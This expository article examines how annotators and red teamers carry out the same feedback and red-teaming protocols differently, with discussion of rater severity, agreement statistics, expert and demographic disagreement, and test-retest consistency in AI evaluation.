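# Variation in how human feedback and red-teaming protocols are carried out, and its effect on AI evaluation results

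## What can vary when people rate or attack an AI model?

Human judgement shapes much of the behaviour of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers pay people to compare or score a model's answers, and use the results to train the model and to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. They also recruit people, called red teamers, to attack the model by trying to make it behave in ways the developer does not want. Both rating and red teaming follow a protocol, a written procedure that sets out who takes part, what instructions they get and what they record.

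People carry out the same protocol differently. Some read every answer twice while others skim, and some count bad medical advice as "harmful" while others think only of insults. The execution of a protocol is what participants actually do, and implementation heterogeneity is the variation in execution between people, teams or occasions under the same protocol. Even simple tasks produce some. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of taste in art, 15 experts rated paintings with the same software and scoring guide, and had to look at each picture for at least five seconds. Individual experts' median time per painting ranged from 12 to 46 seconds.

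### How a feedback task works

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback protocol in enough detail to follow step by step. The project, at the chipmaker NVIDIA, released about 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators (people who label, score or compare model outputs).

The organisers choose what the annotator sees. Each task consists of a prompt from a real conversation with a chatbot and an answer from each of two models. The annotator can only flag a task as unsuitable, for instance because it contains someone's personal data, and is expected under the guidelines to use discretion when doing so.

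Next the annotator reads both answers and scores each from 1 to 5 on five scales, such as correctness and helpfulness. The protocol defines each score. Annotators may use a search engine to check facts but may not use AI tools. Searching is optional, so one annotator may catch an error that another misses.

The annotator then compares the two responses by choosing one of seven options, which are three strengths of preference in each direction and "neither response is valid". They also write a justification of 10 to 50 words. A gap of 0 to 1 point between the two helpfulness scores should mean "slightly better", 1 to 2 points "better", and 2 or more points "much better". Because these ranges share endpoints, an annotator who sees a gap of exactly one point can justify either "slightly better" or "better". Slight preferences may also rest on personal taste. If the responses seem tied, the annotator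 should favour the shorter one, or decide for themselves if the lengths are equal.

The organisers then have three to five annotators judge each pair independently. They average the three scores closest to one another, but drop the pair if those three are more than two points apart.

Other projects differ in how much they leave to annotators' judgement. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) requires annotators to pick a winner, hides which model wrote each report, and lets annotators start only after they match at least 80% of a set of reference answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by contrast, Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a wide range of views would be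 as valuable as a smaller, tidier dataset. When the researchers later judged a sample themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The choices then train a reward model, which learns to score any answer by how much people would like it. Developers use those scores in turn to train the language model, rewarding it for high-scoring answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard bridge from choices to scores, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. In words, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. In symbols:

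P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward of answer A, and the S-shaped function σ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The predictions depend only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so adding ten points to every reward leaves them unchanged, as Liu and colleagues note. This helps when raters (people or programs that give scores or labels) differ in severity, the tendency to score lower than other raters do on the same material, because severity cancels out of a comparison if it affects both answers equally. But the formula has no term for the person who chose. If many annotators favour long answers, the fitted rewards will be higher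 for longer answers, as if length were quality.

### How a red-teaming task works

A red-teaming exercise starts from a threat model, which describes the system, the people who might misuse it and the harm that could follow. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the choice of threat model influences all the others because it determines what testers may try and which outputs count as harmful.

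*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks. The organisers assigned red teamers to models at random and did not tell them which model they faced. The instructions asked for open-ended conversations that would make the AI "behave badly", with a short list of example topics. Red teamers chose their own topic, wording and level of effort, but had to stick to one topic per attack and write down their plan beforehand. After each turn, the screen showed two possible replies, and the red teamer picked the more harmful one. The organisers left "harmful" undefined because they saw the concept as complex and subjective. They asked for four turns per conversation but did not enforce the number.

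After an attack, a person or program called the judge decides whether it worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. In Anthropic's exercise, attackers first rated their own success from 0 to 4. Three other people then re-judged 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale.

Other protocols split these roles. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with seven applications from five organisations. According to NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers*, red teamers do the attacking and separate assessors label the outputs. NIST's *ARIA Annotation* describes the assessors' protocol, which includes training, a fixed labelling scheme, feedback and calibration, and a quality check.

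The judge is often an AI rather than a person. CSET found AI scorers in over half of the 18 testing tools it examined, and explicit support for human scoring in none. Red-teaming papers may also leave their criterion for success unstated. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 such papers, reports that researchers often took the criterion from earlier datasets or tools.

Protocols themselves differ a great deal. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and identified thirteen dimensions along which the instructions vary. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some instructions never defined harm, while others listed categories with criteria for each. In simulations that changed only the instructions and kept the same AI attacker, success rates were higher when the instructions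 gave examples of harm and lower when they explicitly defined it. Two exercises with different instructions should therefore produce somewhat different results, and a gap between those results is weak evidence of a difference in execution. Differing results are harder to explain when the instructions match.

### People, teams and occasions

Results can differ under a single protocol because different people carried it out, because a different team recruited and trained those people, or because the same person did the work on another day. Measurement science has long distinguished these cases. JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, covers repeated measurements with the same procedure, operators, equipment and location over a short time. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a French teaching resource, adds two looser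 conditions: intermediate precision, where the location stays the same but time passes and the operators may change, and reproducibility, where the locations also differ. The three conditions correspond roughly to one annotator on two occasions, several annotators in one team, and several teams. Annotators, unlike laboratory scales, remember their earlier answers, so the match is inexact.

Most projects ask each person only once, so it is easy to overlook that the same person's judgments can vary between occasions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons.

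Teams differ in which people they recruit and how they prepare them. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises. They found that crowds with little time focused on attacks that succeeded easily, while hand-picked experts set other priorities and explored them in more detail. But the teams also had different resources and goals, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the protocol from the effect of how it was carried out.

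### Noise, bias and who rates what

An annotator who occasionally clicks the wrong button adds noise, which is variation that averages out as independent judgements accumulate. Bias is a shift in one direction that remains however many judgements one collects in the same way, as when an annotator marks everything half a point low. Whether that bias distorts a comparison depends on which annotators rate which outputs.

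Suppose two models are equally good, with a true mean score of 5.0. One rater scores 0.5 too low and another 0.5 too high. Leaving noise aside, these are the scores they would give:

| | Severe rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Model B | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If the severe rater scores only model A and the lenient rater scores only model B, model A averages 4.5 and model B averages 5.5, so model B appears to lead by one point. Ten thousand more ratings from the same two people would make that gap look more certain without shrinking it. If both raters score both models, each model averages 5.0.

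The second arrangement is a crossed design, in which every rater judges every item and every system. In a nested design, like the first arrangement, each rater judges only some of them.

Adding new raters reduces the error caused by differences in rater severity, while collecting more ratings from the same raters does not. Suppose severity varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and raters are randomly assigned to models. With one rater per model, the gap between two models' average scores due to severity alone has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. With fifty raters per model, it falls to 0.1. Differences in severity therefore act as bias when the raters stay fixed, and as noise when an evaluation draws many new raters.

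If no rule governs who rates what, a lenient rater may score most of one system's output. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in machine translation, using nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators to simulate repeat evaluations. For English–German, giving all systems' translations of a text to the same rater roughly doubled the chance that a repeat evaluation would preserve the direction of every significant difference between systems.

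In that design, each rater sees every system but only some of the texts, so it is crossed for systems but nested for texts. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) found that, for the same number of judgements, this design compared systems at least as reliably as one in which several people judged the same summaries, and usually more reliably.

Crossing removes the effect of a rater's severity but not of their taste for one system over another. Steen and Markert simulated evaluations of equally good systems by annotators who differed in both severity and taste. When three annotators each judged all 100 documents, standard significance tests found a difference in about 40% of runs, rather than the intended 5%. The tests treated every judgement as independent, but all the judgements reflected the tastes of the same three people. An analysis that separates the variation due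 to raters, items and other sources (the variance components) avoids this error.

NVIDIA's data have a nested design at the level of teams, because one vendor, Scale AI, supplied the annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and another, Translated, supplied those for prompts in languages other than English. Scale AI's annotators tended to call one answer clearly better, while Translated's gave more hedged verdicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to judge more firmly, but also that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, may have been easier, so that the answers differed less. The coding prompts came from the same collection and still drew firm verdicts, which is weak evidence against the second explanation. The two vendors never rated the same material, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

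### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers often summarize the differences between raters with an agreement figure, but a raw percentage can overstate how consistent they are. Suppose two annotators each flag 10 of 100 items as harmful and agree on 90 of the 100. Both flag the same 5 items, each flags another 5 alone, and neither flags the remaining 85. They agree on only 5 of the 15 items that either of them flagged.

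Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved. If each annotator flagged 10% of items at random, both would flag 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement, which here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each annotator had flagged half the items, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

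Related statistics cover other cases. Fleiss's kappa extends kappa to three or more raters. Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing ratings and can treat near misses on an ordered scale as smaller disagreements. The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores and gives the share of their total variation that comes from real differences between the items.

Agreement figures depend on the scale and on how the organisers processed the data. When Ganguli and colleagues compared the attackers' ratings of their own success with those of the three reviewers, Fleiss's kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure. Filtering can matter even more. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the predecessor of NVIDIA's dataset, reports an agreement of 0.489 for its raw preferences. For the released version, which excludes outlying verdicts and the pairs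 that divided annotators most, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, of 0.878. The higher figure describes the cleaned dataset, so it is a poor guide to how people carry out the protocol.

An evaluation can be reliable even when annotators agree little on single items. Steen and Markert used sixty annotators per task, and their agreement (alpha) on individual summaries was between 0.18 and 0.43. When the judgements were split into halves that shared neither annotators nor documents, the two sets of system scores correlated at 0.91 to 0.98. Most of the disagreement was noise, and averaging over many people removed it. Averaging would not have removed a bias shared by all sixty annotators, and neither the alpha nor the correlation would have revealed one.

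## How much do annotators differ when they follow the same instructions?

Most of the disagreement among Steen and Markert's annotators was noise, so averaging could remove it. Averaging helps less when annotators apply different standards, which can happen even among specialists who have studied the same scoring guide.

### Three psychiatrists and one scoring guide

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health problems. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote 90 responses each. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. They then scored each response independently, without knowing which model had written it. They used a scale from 1 to 5 for each of eight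 factors, including correctness, empathy, the severity of potential harm, and "boundaries", meaning how clear a response was about the chatbot's limitations.

Agreement among the three psychiatrists was poor on every factor. The intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and under a common guideline anything below 0.40 is poor. For all factors together, the ICC was 0.27 for a single psychiatrist's ratings. It was 0.53 for the average of all three, which is fair under the same guideline.

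An ICC also falls when the items are similar, so these figures may be low partly because four capable models wrote similar answers. But the scores for boundaries were far apart, with psychiatrist A averaging 3.8 and psychiatrist C averaging 2.1. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that A rated 4.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which means that the psychiatrists disagreed more than chance would predict. A consistent gap between their scores can produce this result even if they didn't rank the responses in opposite orders. If psychiatrist A gave every response a 4 and psychiatrist C gave every response a 2, their scores would always differ by two points, whereas two scores drawn at random from the whole set would match about half the time.

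In interviews after the rating, C reported giving a high boundaries score only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, which few did. A accepted any response that did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, A prioritized avoiding harm, B considered whether the user would go on to seek help, and C emphasized the user's cultural background. People's explanations of their own decisions can be unreliable, but C's account fits the scores, because a rule that few responses satisfy would produce almost all low scores.

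Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held different, defensible views of what an AI should do. The boundaries scores also fit a more modest explanation, that A and C understood the scale differently. If the guide had specified whether a response needs an explicit reminder, their scores might have been closer, even if they still disagreed about the rule. Differences in how harshly the psychiatrists scored overall explain less. B's scores for empathy and boundaries were strongly correlated (0.90) and A's much less so (0.40), so A and B seem to have had different ideas of how these qualities relate.

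The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses to suicidal users than about responses on ADHD. Their scores differed from the mean by an average of 0.60 points for suicide and 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues emphasize this gap because labels matter most where mistakes are dangerous, but it is small (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26). The harm ratings are hard to interpret because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm.

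Three people can't show how common such differences are, and Jafari and colleagues present their result only as proof that the differences exist. Disagreement was milder in a much larger set of medical judgements. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who marked whether a chatbot's answer met a specific criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians marking at random at that rate would split on about 35% of cases, so their agreement was better than chance but far from complete.

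Removing the votes of seven outlier physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, and consistent differences in leniency explained little of the variation. The physicians' results may differ from the psychiatrists' because the physicians judged a yes-or-no criterion, which leaves less room for a personal standard than a five-point scale for "boundaries".

### The same 350 conversations, rated by 123 people

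To study whether disagreement between annotators depends on their social group, researchers need many people from each group to judge the same material, but most projects collect only three to five ratings per item. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced two sets of chatbot conversations with far more ratings per item, from a pool of raters balanced across demographic groups. In the smaller set of 350 conversations, users tried to provoke the chatbot. 123 people each rated whether its response was safe in every conversation, giving 43,050 overall judgements.

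In this crossed design, every annotator rated the same conversations, so a group can't look stricter merely because its members saw worse ones. But there were only 123 annotators, with few in any one combination of age, gender and ethnicity, and adding conversations would not make those few more representative.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) fitted a statistical model to the DICES ratings to estimate the effect of each rater characteristic with the others held constant. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but their combination did. Women reported fewer safety problems than men among Asian raters but more among White and South Asian raters, so the differences would partly cancel in a comparison of all women with all men. Older raters reported fewer problems overall, though this also varied with ethnicity.

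Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for the features of a conversation that led raters to call it unsafe. They listed possible features, such as "the model changes the subject", and used a language model to record which were present in each conversation. For each rater, they fitted a short set of rules that predicted that rater's labels. Under these rules, a conversation is safe unless it has one of several combinations of features. They then compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

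Some raters misunderstood the task and marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the instructions covered only the chatbot's response. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting a harmful remark, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered both acceptable, but Oesterling and colleagues found the safety policy unclear on both.

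Raters of different ages and education levels disagreed about whether some conversations were safe. In one, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded warmly, then asked about Mount Everest. Millennials were more likely than older raters to call this unsafe. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters labelled this reply unsafe, while raters with a high school education or less labelled it safe.

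These examples suggest what the groups disagreed about, but they are weak evidence about the groups in general. Oesterling and colleagues chose them from many fitted rules, and 350 labels per person are few for learning a personal policy. They also tested the method's accuracy mainly on labels from AI models, where the rules matched 71% to 83% of unseen labels, depending on the model and dataset. In one of those datasets, the AI models also disagreed with each other, and any two of the five gave conflicting safety labels on 10% to 20% of the items.

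### How large are the differences between groups?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured differences between annotators in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Participants scored toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness, sensitivity and stereotyping on five-point scales. The analysis adjusted for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity together.

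The large percentage differences reported come from a type of regression that estimates odds, so they are most naturally read as changes in the odds of giving a higher rating. The last column below shows what each change would mean if a person in the comparison group had a 50% chance of rating a response at or above some point on the scale.

| Group | Compared with | Rating | Reported difference | Chance, if 50% in the comparison group |
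|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 18% lower | 45% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | 44% higher | 59% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | 58% higher | 61% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 41% lower | 37% |

Shifts of this size can change an average, but they predict any one person's rating poorly. Ali and colleagues also measured agreement on toxicity within each group and found alphas between 0.33 and 0.44. Members of the same group, such as women or conservatives, disagreed with each other about as much as annotators usually do on such tasks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) likewise found wide differences in preferred responses within each of five countries, in a survey of 15,000 people.

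Which group of annotators gives higher ratings depends on the material. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores than men did, in line with the toxicity result above. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared ratings from people in the group that a text targeted and people outside it. Outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than members did for content about Asian people, but higher ones for content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. An organiser therefore can't assume that members of a targeted group will always be the stricter annotators, or correct for their absence by adding a fixed amount to the ratings.

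Two teams that follow the same protocol could also rank different models first if they recruit different age groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compared people's choices between chatbots by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and found that they differed most by age. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants and ranked first among them. Participants aged 55 and over also declared ties more often than those aged 18 to 34 (12.5% of comparisons against 9.7%).

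### Four causes of disagreement

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to lose weight quickly before a wedding, and it responds with a strict diet plan. Annotators must mark the response as helpful or unhelpful, and they split evenly. There are at least four possible reasons:

- An annotator slipped, for instance by missing the last paragraph or pressing the wrong button.
- They read the word differently. One took "helpful" to mean doing what the user asked, and another took it to mean doing the user good.
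- They hold different values. Two annotators both asked whether the plan would do the user good, but one gave more weight to the user's freedom and the other to the health risk.
- Both answers are reasonable. An annotator who knows nothing about the user's health could defend either verdict, and had to pick one.

Oesterling and colleagues similarly distinguish mistakes in doing the task, unclear policies and differing values, because each needs a different remedy. Better training reduces mistakes and a clearer policy reduces conflicting readings, but when values conflict, someone has to decide whose view should count. They also point out that unclear wording and differing values are hard to separate in practice. For example, rewriting the definition of "helpful" to settle the diet case means choosing between the user's freedom and health.

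For part of the medical data, physicians had separately labelled each question by the kind of uncertainty it involved. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, which would raise a 20% chance of disagreement to 39%. Questions with no settled medical answer produced no more disagreement than others, perhaps because physicians can agree that a good response should admit the uncertainty. Supplying the missing context might therefore remove some disagreement without changing the annotators, though this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

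### When more than one answer is reasonable

Annotators may split between "helpful" and "unhelpful" even when many of them would have accepted either label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) models this by giving each rater a response set, which contains every answer the rater considers reasonable. On a yes-or-no question, the set can be {Yes}, {No} or {Yes, No}. A forced choice makes raters with the set {Yes, No} pick one answer, and the record shows only that answer.

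The model separates what raters believe from how they choose. Write θ for the shares of raters who hold each response set, and F for a table of the chances that a rater with a given set picks each answer. The shares of recorded answers, o, are then

o = Fθ

Suppose 30% of raters accept only Yes, 40% accept only No, and 30% accept both and choose by tossing a coin. The recorded share of Yes is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 45%, and No gets the other 55%, even though 60% of the raters considered Yes a reasonable answer. The record would be the same if 45% had accepted only Yes and 55% only No. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the sets of answers raters consider reasonable can't be determined from forced choices unless the task offers a separate option for each possible set, such as a "Maybe" that raters must use whenever both answers are reasonable.

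An extended version of the model also includes slips. It can be written as o = FEθ, where the added table E gives the chance that a slip turns one response set into another before the rater chooses. A recorded No may then come from a rater who accepts only No, one who accepts both answers and had to pick, or one who meant Yes. The recorded shares alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

Two raters who consider the same answers reasonable can appear to disagree, because one resolves doubtful cases as Yes and the other as No. This matters when developers choose an AI model to replace human raters, since they usually pick the one whose answers best match people's forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues tested that practice on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They had each AI rater pick a single answer to every item and also mark all the reasonable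 ones, and repeated this ten times. The AI raters differed widely in how they handled doubtful cases. When models picked the negative answer on one task about fluent writing, they would also have accepted the positive one between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model.

The researchers then selected AI raters by several measures of agreement with people and tested the selected raters on filtering out unwanted content and estimating how common a property was. In the published version, which covers nine AI raters, Guerdan and colleagues report that raters selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In an earlier version with eight raters, the best one for toxicity ranked seventh by forced choices.

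The experiment is weakest in its human data. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted another answer, and they varied that assumption over the range they had found in the AI raters. The results show how much damage forced choices can do, but not how often people hold more than one answer. That could be measured in a small extra study. In the experiments, collecting both forced choices and response sets on just 100 items recovered most of the benefit of collecting response sets for every item.

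Many feedback protocols make annotators choose between two answers even when they consider them equally good. NVIDIA's rule is to favour the shorter answer, which makes annotators resolve ties the same way, but the data don't record which pairs were ties.

### Should disagreement be averaged away?

The usual method of training a reward model treats disagreement between annotators as measurement error. As Liu and colleagues describe it, each response has one underlying reward and people's choices are noisy readings of it, so more labels give a better estimate. This is practical because most developers need one score per response. It is also the right way to treat mistakes. The DICES raters who judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's response had misunderstood the task, and treating their labels as a minority opinion about safety would preserve the mistake. Averaging would not fully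 remove it, however, because a misunderstanding shared by many raters biases the average.

Jafari and colleagues object that an average of conflicting standards may not represent anyone's view. On boundaries, the midpoint between expert A's and expert C's scores is about 3, which reflects neither A's lenient rule nor C's strict one. They regard averaging as a policy choice about which mistakes a system will make, and recommend recording each expert's approach alongside the scores. They also doubt that discussion would help, since experts who talk long enough may come to agree out of conformity.

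Majority votes have the same problem. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority called safe. They suggest adding the groups' distinctive rules to the majority's, so that a model learns about every group's concerns. But these rules can only make a conversation count as more unsafe. Adding them would make the policy stricter by giving each group a veto over what counts as safe, and would not help a group that considered the majority too strict.

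Keeping the full spread of ratings can also reduce the number of ratings an evaluation needs. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used DICES to simulate two models, one that reproduced human ratings and one whose ratings they had altered at random in 30% of cases. They needed 1,000 ratings to detect the difference when they compared the full distributions, but 5,000 when they first reduced each conversation to its most common rating. The simulation somewhat favours this result because it defines the better model as the one that matches the whole spread of human opinion. The lost information matters less to a developer who only wants to know what most people think.

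Much of the dispute turns on which cause is at work, and a single round of ratings rarely settles that. Each cause should leave a different trace if researchers ask again, clarify the instructions or let people mark more than one answer:

| Cause | Same person, asked again | After a clearer definition | When people can mark several answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The error usually disappears | Little change | Little change |
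| Different readings | Disagreement remains | Disagreement shrinks | Most disagreement remains |
| Different values | Disagreement remains | Disagreement remains unless the definition dictates the answer | Most disagreement remains |
| Several reasonable answers | The answer may change | Disagreement shrinks if the definition covers doubtful cases | People's sets of answers overlap |

A direct test would be for psychiatrist A to rescore the responses using psychiatrist C's rule, and for C to rescore them using A's. If each could reproduce the other's scores, they saw the same things in the responses and differed only about the standard. Asking each whether they would adopt the other's rule once they understood it would then help to distinguish a difference in interpretation from a difference in values. The original study included no repeat ratings, so it provides no measure of how consistently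 each psychiatrist applied their own rule. Repeating the question is the simplest of these checks, but a changed answer may mean either that the person made a mistake or that they found both answers reasonable.

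## Does the same annotator give the same answer twice?

In a test-retest check, the same person judges the same item on two occasions, and researchers count how often the two answers match. Agreement between annotators doesn't measure this, because two annotators who disagree with each other may each give the same answer both times.

The share of matching answers understates how often each single answer is right. Suppose an annotator has a settled answer to every two-way choice, and on each occasion slips and gives the other one with probability e. If the slips are independent, the answers match when the annotator slips on neither occasion or on both:

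P(match) = (1 − e)² + e²

Setting this to 0.80 gives e ≈ 0.11, so an annotator with 80% self-agreement slips on about 11% of answers. This is lower than the 20% mismatch rate because a slip in just one of the two answers produces a mismatch.

The calculation is wrong if an annotator's errors in the two rounds are not independent. Annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it, and an annotator who misreads a sentence the same way both times makes an error that repeating the question won't reveal. The calculation also assumes that the annotator has a settled answer. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will give matching answers half the time, which the formula converts to an error rate of 50%, even though they had no settled answer to begin with.

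### Recent repeats

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study in which ten participants made their choices again after three days, also recorded how strong each preference was the first time.

| First verdict | Same answer favoured three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Participants repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, but about one in four strong preferences still changed. The sample is too small to estimate the 15-point gap precisely. A rough 95% interval runs from −7 to 37 points, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because each person contributed several comparisons. If every mismatch were a reversal, the formula above would imply a slip rate of 20% per occasion, but some mismatches may be moves to a tie, since participants could also answer "about the same".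 The researchers nevertheless kept only the "much better" verdicts when they tested their reward model.

Annotators gave nearly the same ratings the second time in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026). Eight annotators rated how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale, and each saw three pairs again, in reversed order and at least 12 items later. Of the 24 repeated ratings of overall similarity, 16 were identical to the first rating and the other eight differed by one point. Two different annotators were more than one point apart in 22% of comparisons.

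None of the 24 repeats showed a larger change, but the true rate of such changes could still be as high as about 12%. The repeats were in the same survey, so annotators may have remembered their first rating. Judging similarity is also a different task from choosing the better answer.

Repeats within one sitting can also miss changes between days. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled uses of a rhetorical device in research papers. When 80 items reappeared unannounced, the first annotator gave the same label to 61 and the second to 67. The second annotator called 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in the next, which was labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch. The researchers had analysed the first batch by then, which may have primed the annotator. The items came in random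 order, so such a shift affects every group of papers alike and distorts comparisons between groups less than the rates themselves.

Annotators agree with themselves far more often when rules determine the answer. The sole annotator in *Correction as Annotation* (2026), who labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents, made the same decision more than 99% of the time when phrases recurred weeks or months later. Recurring phrases are the easiest to label consistently, so this figure is an upper bound. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time but gave the segments different labels. Judging whether a chatbot was helpful is probably more like interpreting a myth than labelling Latin grammar.

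### Do annotators have preferences to report?

Calling a changed answer a slip assumes that the annotator had a preference in the first place. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this assumption often fails for human feedback, especially on questions of value. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion.

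The paper distinguishes four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude comes from an annotator who has no view and answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is a view that the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so different wording may produce a different view.
- A measurement artifact reflects a problem with the task, such as a misunderstood scale or a response that the annotator didn't read.
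- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, though it may still be unsettled.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, eliciting constructed preferences more carefully, and repairing the task when it produces artifacts. They would train on genuine preferences, including those that conflict.

They propose four consistency tests to tell the responses apart. An answer that changes when the item is repeated later suggests a non-attitude, and one that changes when the item is reworded suggests a constructed preference. An answer that changes when the order of presentation is reversed points to low effort or a problem with the task, while conflicting answers across items that involve the same value suggest that the annotator has no coherent position. They acknowledge that none of the tests catches someone who consistently applies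 an unusual reading of the instructions. Psychiatrist C, for example, would pass all four if C always required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI.

The researchers applied these ideas to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. In an appendix, they used the same similarity threshold but reported about 24,000 inconsistent pairs among 44,000 in PRISM (55%), so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

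For a stricter test, they narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and later as evasive.

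PluriHarms examined seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three to be equivalent requests in different words. On those three pairs, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Consistent annotators also gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average. If these findings hold, inconsistent annotators add noise and also bias the labels toward rating prompts as less harmful.

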